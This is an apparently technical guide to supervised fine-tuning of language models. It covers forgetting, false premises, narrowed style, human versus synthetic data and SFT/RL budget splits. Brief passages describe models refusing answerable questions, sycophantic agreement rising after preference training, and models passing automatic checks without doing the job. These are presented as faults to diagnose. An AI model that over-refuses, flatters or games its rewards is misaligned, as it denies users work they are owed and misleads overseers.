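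A model trained on ordinary replies can catch some false premises. In one test, Becker and colleagues' standard SFT model refused 56.6% of the false-premise questions, and the version trained only on claims it could recall refused 64.1%. But 26% of the second model's refusals were to good questions, compared with 17% of the first model's. Removing unknown facts is therefore a poor substitute for examples of the missing behavior. Ouyang and colleagues recommend adversarial data collection, in which people look for prompts that the model gets wrong. A labeler can then write a reply that corrects the premise, which is more useful than a refusal.

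The new prompts should include sensible questions that resemble the ones with false premises. If every question in the training data about eating something odd has a false premise, the model may learn to reject all such questions, including a sensible one about eating insects.

InstructGPT also had trouble with requests that set several conditions at once, such as one for ten movies made in the 1930s and set in France. More examples may help, but this request also requires knowledge of old films, so the developer should first check whether the model can meet each condition separately.

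Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT's hedging came partly from the ranking stage, so rewriting the SFT replies might not fix it. A developer can check by asking the model saved after SFT and the finished model the same simple questions. If only the finished model hedges, the rankings need correcting.

### Lost abilities

SFT changes the same parameters that the model's other abilities depend on. If no training example uses a skill, the loss doesn't penalize updates that damage it. Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting, and the lost facts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments are one form of it.

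Several recent studies compare SFT with RL. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that RL did about as well on the new task while consistently forgetting less. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability that the original model gives to a reply y, and q(y) is the probability after training. If the two models give every reply the same probability, the result is zero. If the original model gives two replies a probability of 0.5 each and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the result is 0.51.

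RL tends to keep this number small because it trains on replies the model wrote itself, which were already fairly probable. A labeler's reply can contain words that the model would almost never have chosen, and those words cause the largest updates in SFT. When the researchers ran SFT on specially chosen targets that solved the task, the model forgot as little as it did with RL. This suggests that the choice of replies matters more than the algorithm.

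The link between KL divergence and forgetting is weaker in some studies than in others. Lambert reports that KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the *RL's Razor* experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with RL, but the correlation was only 0.52, which explains about 27% of the variation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions and found that RL preserved more of the model's earlier internal structure, even where its KL divergence was no lower. RL also improved less on the new task, so part of its advantage may come from having learned less.

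How broadly a model forgets also depends on the source of the replies. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained two smaller models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from the Qwen family, on replies from a larger Qwen model. The Gemma model forgot much more broadly than the Qwen model, which beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Human writers resemble neither family, so hand-written replies may carry a higher risk of forgetting than replies from a related model.

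The comparisons with RL may also be unfair to SFT. Developers usually choose the learning rate that gives the best score on the new task, and that rate can cause more forgetting than necessary. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that SFT forgets far less when developers choose settings for both new and old skills. This is a strong objection because forgetting is so sensitive to the learning rate. RL probably has an advantage, but its size in a well-tuned run is uncertain.

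RL can also weaken abilities. During InstructGPT's RL stage, scores fell on reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing in pretraining text. A stronger penalty on KL divergence worked less well and never fully restored the reading scores.

For SFT, Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies. The first updates only the attention layers and freezes the rest. The model then learns the task but almost none of the new facts. The second is self-distillation, which lets the model learn new facts but discourages other changes. The developer trains briefly on known facts, saves a frozen copy, and continues on the full data with an extra term in the loss:

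total loss = ordinary loss + λ × distance from the frozen copy's predictions

λ sets how strongly the copy limits changes to the model. In the experiment with unknown facts, self-distillation reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2. LoRA, which usually preserves earlier knowledge fairly well, did little better than ordinary SFT in this test.

The remedies also worked on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the collection of model-written replies. With ordinary SFT, accuracy on held-out facts fell 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. A judge model rated the self-distilled model's replies slightly higher than those from ordinary SFT, and the attention-only model's slightly lower.

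Knowledge tests miss some of the damage SFT can do. *CapTrack* (2026), which studied further training on legal and medical material, found that robustness and default behavior suffered most, and that instruction fine-tuning did more harm than preference training. A developer should therefore run a broad set of tests before and after SFT. The developer should also read some of the failed answers, since a score can collapse just because the scoring program no longer recognizes the format, as happened in one of the Olmo 3 trials.

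### Narrowed style

Most prompts have many good replies, but an SFT collection usually contains only one for each. Every update makes that wording more likely and the alternatives less likely. Some loss of variety is intended, as in LIMA, which selected replies in a single style. It becomes a fault when the model gives every story the same plot or makes the same mistake each time it tries a problem.

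Schmidt and colleagues warn that ordinary SFT can cause "a collapse in generation diversity". The clearest measurements come from mathematics, where researchers can let a model try each problem 16 times. Avg@16 is the average share of correct attempts, and Pass@16 is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. If a model is right 20% of the time on every problem and its attempts are independent, its Pass@16 will be about 97%. If it repeats the same attempt 16 times, its Pass@16 will be only about 20%.

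Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) used these scores in *PriFT* to study versions of SFT that weight some tokens more than others. One existing method gives more weight to tokens to which the model currently assigns high probability. Training makes those tokens more likely, which increases their weight further, so the model concentrates on a few tokens that were likely early on. When the team instead computed the token weights with a frozen copy of the original model, Pass@16 rose by 14.76 points on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their approach scored 3.97 points higher on Avg@16 and 8.75 points higher on Pass@16 than the best earlier method, which suggests that much of the benefit came from greater variety.

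Ordinary SFT, which weights every token equally, showed a milder form of this concentration, so these results are only indirect evidence that SFT on hand-written replies makes a model's prose monotonous. Another hint comes from InstructGPT, where labelers comparing models' continuations of a text liked the SFT-only model's least. Ouyang and colleagues thought these continuations might be very short or degenerate. Most of the labelers' own replies had been short, so the model may have copied their brevity.

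To check whether fine-tuning has narrowed the range of a model's replies, a developer can sample 16 replies to each of a few dozen open-ended prompts and compare their openings, lengths and main ideas. The developer can then compare the training replies in the same way. If those also sound alike, perhaps because labelers secretly used the same chatbot, the model has learned the similarity from its training data, and the developer needs more writers or several different replies to the same prompt. If the training replies vary and the model's don't, the developer can first try training for fewer epochs.

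### Errors that build on one another

In SFT, the model always continues from a labeler's words. Labelers rarely write a mistake and then correct it, so the model gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Schulman counted continuing an earlier mistake as one cause of hallucination, along with accepting a false premise and failing to express doubt.

Longer replies give errors more room to accumulate. Suppose the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong at each token and, in the worst case, every token after the first error is wrong too. A 50-token reply will contain about 0.13 wrong tokens on average, and a 500-token reply about 12. A reply ten times as long has nearly 100 times as many wrong tokens because the model has more chances to go wrong and more text can follow the first error.

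Real models do better than this, since they can sometimes notice a mistake and correct it. The size of the problem in modern assistants is also hard to measure, because long replies usually answer harder questions. A more direct test is to take correct replies, insert one mistake halfway through, and let the model continue from there. If it usually builds on the mistake, it needs training on correcting mistakes.

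SFT can provide some of that training. The developer collects faulty partial replies from the model, and labelers continue each one by admitting the error and correcting it. The loss should count only the labeler's continuation, or the model will also learn to make the mistake. RL deals with the problem more generally, because the model trains on its own text from the start.

### Matching symptoms to causes

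Several of these faults look alike in a single reply, so the test should come before the fix.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, changing answers about obscure subjects | Replies contain facts the base model lacks | Ask the base model about the claims in the replies, several times each | Remove those claims or write "I don't know" replies; stop training earlier |
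| Refuses questions it can answer | Too many refusals, or refusals that don't match what it knows | Ask questions that the base model answers reliably | Replace wrong refusals with answers; add harmless prompts that resemble refused ones |
| Accepts false premises | Few such prompts in the data | Pair false-premise questions with similar valid ones | Add both kinds, with replies that correct the false premises |
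| Hedges on simple questions | Rankings that reward caution, or hedged training replies | Compare the model saved after SFT with the finished one | Correct the rankings if only the finished model hedges; otherwise edit the replies |
| Worse at an earlier skill | Forgetting | Run the same tests before and after SFT, and read the failures | Lower the learning rate, mix in examples of the skill, or use self-distillation |
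| Replies all sound alike | Uniform training replies or too many epochs | Sample 16 replies per prompt and compare them with the training replies | Add writers and alternative replies, or train for fewer epochs |
| Long replies go wrong partway through | Little practice in recovering from its own mistakes | Insert a mistake and let the model continue | Add corrections of the model's own drafts, or use RL |

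## When to use hand-written replies and when to use something else

In 2022, OpenAI paid labelers to write replies and to rank its model's outputs. Developers can now also train on model-written replies or on automatic rewards, where a program or a judge model scores each attempt.

### What InstructGPT's comparison showed

Labelers liked plain GPT-3 least, followed by GPT-3 with a good prompt, then the SFT model, and they most liked InstructGPT, the model trained further on rankings. Ouyang and colleagues found the prompt with little effort, through a contest in which two of them each spent an hour looking for good ones. The largest InstructGPT model beat plain GPT-3 in 85% of direct comparisons and the SFT model in about 73%.

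The main advantage of rankings is that labelers can recognize a good reply they couldn't have written. Rankings also produce a lot of data quickly. Labelers ranked between four and nine outputs at a time, and ranking nine outputs gives 36 comparison pairs. But the result doesn't show that rankings can replace written replies. The final model started from the SFT model and also used rankings for another 33,000 prompts, so it took much more human work than SFT alone.

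Versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the public collections FLAN and T0 did about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt. Both did worse than the model fine-tuned on 12,700 examples from labelers, though each was trained on about a million examples. In comparisons with that model, labelers preferred the FLAN model 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8%.

Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons why public collections worked less well than hand-written replies. First, public collections favor tasks that a program can grade easily, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, the public collections lacked the variety of real requests. So the number of examples mattered less than whether they resembled the work the model would do.

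| Source of signal | What it needs | Main limit | When it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written replies | People who can write a better reply than the model | Slow and expensive | No available model gives the desired reply |
| Synthetic replies | A model that already does the task well | The teacher's faults recur throughout the data | Common tasks and small budgets |
| Human rankings | A model that sometimes replies well, and people who can tell | Rankers may reward what merely looks good | Quality is easier to judge than to produce |
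| Automatic rewards | A reliable check, and a model that sometimes passes it | The model may pass the check without doing the job | A program can verify the result |

### From Self-Instruct to mostly synthetic data

Self-Instruct, an early method for making synthetic examples, started with a small set of human-written instructions. GPT-3 then produced many more instructions, along with the replies (*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, 2026). Magpie, a later method, doesn't need the starting set because an assistant model writes both the user's request and the answer. By the time of Tülu 3, in 2024, people wrote only a small part of the replies.

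Human-written prompts may still be worth using. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) paired real users' requests from a public collection of chats with new replies written by a model. After training on 49,052 of these examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.20 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.61 for the same number from Magpie. With 300,000 examples each, the gap was smaller, with scores of 6.54 and 6.40. Where the same model wrote both sets of replies, the difference must come from the prompts.

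### Human and synthetic replies to the same questions

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, compared human-written and model-written answers more directly. They took up to 1,000 questions from each of five collections with worked human answers, had GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer the same questions, and fine-tuned two small chat models on each set of answers. The table gives the percentage of test questions that one of the two models, Mistral 7B, got right.

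| Training questions | Human answers | GPT-4's answers | Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 43.4 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| MATH (algebra) | 20.6 | 30.2 | 27.7 |
| ECQA (common sense) | 68.0 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| HumanEval (code) | 32.3 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
| MBPP (code) | 27.6 | 35.4 | 37.0 |

Llama 2 13B gained less with GPT-4's answers, but it gained on all five, by 0.2 to 6.4 points. The human answers also did more harm to other skills. After training on the common-sense questions, Mistral's GSM8K score fell from 41.3% to 25.8% with human answers but rose to 46.2% with GPT-4's.

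The extra steps in GPT-4's answers can't fully explain their advantage over human answers. When GPT-4 wrote even longer algebra solutions, averaging 452 tokens instead of 327, Mistral's score after training on them dropped from 30.2% to 23.9%. Ren and colleagues think that a model learns better from "familiar" text, to which it already assigns a high probability. Both small models assigned much higher probabilities to model-written answers than to human ones. This explanation also fits the evidence that improbable words in a labeler's reply cause large updates and more forgetting. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) turns the idea into a method for choosing the answer style that best suits a given model.

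Training data can be familiar to a model, meaning that the model has a low loss on it before training, and still work poorly for SFT. In *SynthDemo-RL* (2026), a robot-control model succeeded 97.7% of the time after SFT on human demonstrations, but only 56.7% of the time after SFT on the same number of synthetic ones. The researchers then made the synthetic movements more like human ones, which brought the untrained model's loss on them slightly below its loss on the human data. On the tasks where they tried this, success rose only from 55.3% to 60.2%.

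The comparison by Ren and colleagues has a serious limitation for anyone thinking of hiring labelers. Its human answers were solutions from existing test collections, often very short, and nobody had asked the writers to reply as an ideal assistant would. The result shows that GPT-4's explanations are better training material than an ordinary answer key, but a careful expert writing replies specifically for training might still do better than GPT-4.

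### The same budget spent on people or models

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic data at equal cost. Each example was a pair of replies, one marked as better. They fine-tuned three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on the better replies, then trained them on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. They priced a human-labeled pair at $1.30, while a synthetic pair cost one or two cents. A budget of $1,000 therefore bought 769 human pairs or more than 50,000 synthetic ones.

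Synthetic data brought most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars. Adding more did little after that, and at $1,000 one model's helpfulness score had fallen from 87.6% to 79.4%. Human data needed about $13,000 to catch up on helpfulness, and at that budget it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. It didn't catch up on summarization. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources was generally worse than spending it all on the better one.

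These results are mainly about human judgment rather than human writing. In HelpSteer3, the best of the human collections, people compared assistants' replies instead of writing their own. The human and synthetic sets also had different prompts, and a model judged the results. Data from people, whether judgments or writing, is not necessarily good. All three models became less helpful after training on a collection that used Reddit votes as preferences.

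### Instructions at pretraining scale

Synthetic data can also be plentiful enough to replace ordinary pretraining text. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, made more than a billion prompt-reply pairs in four steps:

1. They collected about 21.5 million requests from chat logs, search engines, forums and other sources, and turned about 18 million into templates, such as "Compare and contrast" followed by two blanks.
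2. A search program matched each web document with templates that it could both fill in and answer.
3. A small model filled the blanks and put together an answer, with at least 80% of the text copied from the document.
4. A judge model graded each pair from 1 to 5, and the team kept those with at least a 4.

They then trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same number of tokens, some from these pairs and some from the original documents. After about 300 billion tokens, the model trained on the pairs scored 33.0% on MixEval, a mixture of questions from academic tests, and the model trained on the documents scored 24.0%. On general requests, a judge preferred the replies of the model trained on the pairs 63.6% of the time.

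The ordinary model had no SFT before the test, so developers would normally fix part of its disadvantage. *It's All Training* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, using a different synthetic collection. Two models pretrained on ordinary text went through post-training before the test and still scored 11 to 17 points below the model pretrained on synthetic text. But these models had only 600 million parameters, and the two ordinary ones did no better than chance on MMLU. We can't conclude much from either experiment about a model hundreds of times larger.

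### Copying the teacher's mistakes

A model that learns from another model's replies may pick up its faults. The OLMo 2 developers noticed that some of their models invented a knowledge cutoff date or started replies with "As an AI language model". They linked both problems to synthetic examples that mentioned cutoff dates, and filtered those examples out for two of the later models (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*).

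Other faults are harder to filter because no single example shows them. In half of Olmo 3's main preference data, the better reply came from a large Qwen model and the worse one from a very small one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed with users when it shouldn't. The rate more than doubled after preference training and stayed high through RL. As the title indicates, the habit can spread through data that has nothing to do with agreeing.

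An older objection is that copying a strong model teaches its style more than its knowledge. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch) repeats this objection, and its method partly answers it, since the content of each reply comes from a document rather than from the teacher model's memory.

A teacher's usual performance doesn't have to limit the student either. A developer can let the teacher try a problem many times, give it tools, and keep only the answers that pass a check. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that SFT on such answers can produce behavior that the base model rarely or never showed. It concludes that comparing SFT with RL makes no sense unless we know where the SFT replies came from. In *Optimsyn* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student matched or beat some of its teachers on humanities and social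 science questions.

Lambert's rule of thumb for preference data, which also helps here, is that human data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias. Different labelers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out in a large collection. A single teacher model repeats the same mistakes, so collecting more of its replies won't help. This may be why synthetic data stopped helping so early in Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, where a single 8-billion-parameter model wrote all of it.

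The case for synthetic replies is strong for mathematics and code, where a program can remove wrong answers. It is weaker for tact or honesty, because the model that checks the replies may have the same faults as the one that wrote them.

### Why RL needs no written solution, but often needs SFT

If a program can check the final answer, nobody has to write the solution, because RL trains the model on its own attempts. The developer needs only problems, a checking program, and a model that sometimes solves them. The model can also find methods that no labeler would have used.

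The requirement that the model sometimes succeeds is the reason for doing some SFT first. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, describe a task with T steps, all of which must be right to earn a reward. If the model gets each step right with probability P, then

chance of a reward = P^T

If a task takes 12 steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, only one attempt in 4,096 earns a reward. If SFT raises the chance for each step to 80%, about one attempt in 15 does. SFT can do this because it corrects every step without needing a successful attempt first. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 showed the same effect when trained on GSM8K. With RL alone, its reward stayed near zero at first, while versions that had been through SFT improved quickly.

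SFT also teaches the model to lay out its reasoning. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) applied DPO directly to a base model that often answered mathematics problems in a word or two, even when told to work step by step. Training on ten thousand preference pairs did not teach it the required format, but replacing a tenth of them with SFT examples did. On tests like GSM8K, spending even less than 10% of the budget on SFT before DPO improved results by 15 to 20%.

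A strong base model can go straight to RL without SFT, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did. For a weaker model or a harder task, fine-tuning on a few hundred good solutions first costs little and lowers the risk that the model learns nothing from RL.

### Dividing the budget

Raghavendra and colleagues got the best results from SFT alone when they had fewer than 1,000 training examples. With more, they got better results when most of the examples were preferences. On three of their four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT. They assumed that a written reply and a preference cost the same.

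The exact split between SFT examples and preferences seems to matter less than this suggests. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, tested budgets of 5,000 to 15,000 examples. On most tasks, the splits that reached at least 90% of the best score covered 55% to 75% of the possible range. They usually covered more of it when SFT examples cost more than preferences.

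A 10% loss is a lot to accept, though. It would turn a score of 80 into 72, which is more than many teams gain from months of work. The more useful result is that good splits for a small model tend to work for a larger one too. The researchers suggest the following test:

1. Take the smallest model in the family and train it with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the planned budget spent on SFT.
2. Keep the splits that reach at least 95% of the best score.
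3. Use the midpoint of that range for the large model.

In 94.3% of cases in their existing runs, this gave the larger model a split that scored within 5% of its best. They trained each model for one task at a time and used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the best split for a general assistant may be harder to predict.

Compute is a separate budget, which SFT and RL share with pretraining. In the theoretical model of Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, pretraining gets the largest share, and using all three stages gives the best result throughout the range they studied. If only one stage can follow pretraining, SFT works better on small compute budgets and RL on large ones. Mistakes in the SFT answers shift the best split towards RL. The model uses single-layer networks and leaves out the cost of obtaining the answers, which is often the largest part of an SFT budget.

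*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much compute should go to RL by training language models on chess games and then on puzzles. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. RL gave limited gains when it started from a poorly pretrained model. In a smaller experiment on mathematics, longer pretraining also made RL more effective.

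The chess experiments also show a risk of RL on problems that are too hard. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favored. On hard ones, it sometimes strengthened correct moves that had been very unlikely, but it also strengthened wrong ones. For the larger models, RL raised the success rate on a single attempt but hardly improved the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts.

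Nobody has found a split of the training budget between SFT and RL that works everywhere. In the theoretical model, RL's best share rises and then falls as the budget grows, while in the chess experiments it kept rising. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) divided eight passes through the data between the two stages and got the best balance of performance on familiar and unfamiliar questions from a little SFT followed by more RL. In *GRADS* (2026), SFT on synthetic records of research tasks produced the clear gains. Another 30 steps of RL didn't raise scores by a statistically clear amount, though they cut the model's use of tools by up to 19.5%. A developer who can do only a very short RL run might do better to improve the SFT data.

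### What people still write in 2026

People still write answers to problems that models get wrong, as in the expert projects Dzieza describes. Lambert reports that some research gets the best results by sending difficult examples to people and the rest to models. He also says that AI companies often see human data as a major advantage over competitors, but that no one has studied whether it gives them finer control over a finished product. The companies' spending is evidence only that they believe human data helps.

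For an assistant's character and refusals, people increasingly write principles instead of replies. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the best-known example. A model answers a prompt, checks the answer against a written principle, such as not encouraging violence, and revises it. After several rounds with different principles, the last version becomes an SFT example. A model also uses the principles to pick the better reply in each pair for preference training.

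Principles can't settle every case, so some developers also collect human decisions. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) fine-tuned commercial models on up to 303 people's judgments about when to depart from a rule, in situations including customer service and hospitality. In the version with written explanations, the target replies averaged only about 18 words.

Writing grading criteria, or rubrics, is the newest of these jobs. In Lambert's example, a museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. The rubric includes hard rules, such as exactly five artifacts from different cultures, and looser principles, such as clear writing. Models now write many rubrics too. *ARES* (2026) generates questions, answers and rubrics together from ordinary documents. But one prompt that Lambert prints for generating rubrics requires an ideal answer as input, so a hand-written reply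 can still be useful even if the model never trains on it directly.

### A decision procedure for three tasks

Since writing costs the most, it makes sense to try the cheaper options first:

1. Write a good prompt with a few examples, and stop there if it works.
2. If a program can check the result, collect problems and use RL. Add a short SFT stage if the model rarely succeeds.
3. Otherwise, have a strong model answer about 100 typical prompts, and ask qualified people to review the replies. If nearly all are good, use synthetic replies.
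4. If the replies vary in quality and people can reliably tell which are better, collect rankings or write grading criteria.
5. Pay people to write replies where every available model fails, or where the developer wants something that no model does by default.

A shop might want its customer-service replies to be short and warm, without repeated apologies. No program can check for warmth, but a prompt with five examples may well be enough. If the model drifts back to its usual style in long conversations, the shop's best staff could write about 200 replies, including some to angry customers and some that refuse a refund. At this scale, the whole budget should go to SFT. Hand-written replies suit this job because the shop wants its own voice, and replies from a general assistant would bring back the habits it wants to remove. If 200 aren't enough, a model can imitate them to produce more,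 and staff can reject any that sound wrong.

**A medical answer.** Synthetic drafts are risky here because a fluent mistake can get past a tired reviewer. Doctors should write the answers that models get wrong and check the drafts of the others, and the developer should make sure that the base model knows the facts in them. Grading criteria can then extend the doctors' work to many more attempts. Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe. A checklist using the weights in Lambert's example for science questions might look like this:

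| Criterion | Weight | Met by the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 5 | Yes |
| Tells the patient to ask a doctor or pharmacist first | 3 | Yes |
| Mentions that another painkiller may be safer | 1 | No |
| Tells the patient to stop taking warfarin | −2 | Yes |

If the score is the total points divided by the maximum possible, this reply gets 6 out of 9, or 67%, even though its advice could cause a stroke. RL might therefore reinforce it more than a vague but harmless reply. For medicine, a dangerous statement should reduce the whole score to zero, and doctors should regularly read the highest-scoring replies.

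To train a model to write maths proofs in a formal language such as Lean, a developer doesn't need people to write solutions, because a program can check every step. The developer does need many statements to prove, including some easy enough for the model, and perhaps a few hundred existing proofs for SFT so that the model learns the language. People should check that each formal statement expresses the intended theorem, because the program will accept a valid proof of the wrong one. If the proof has to be in ordinary English, checking the final answer isn't enough, because the reasoning may still have a gap. Mathematicians' time is better spent writing grading criteria for the essential steps, and proofs that the model can't find, than writing thousands of routine solutions.
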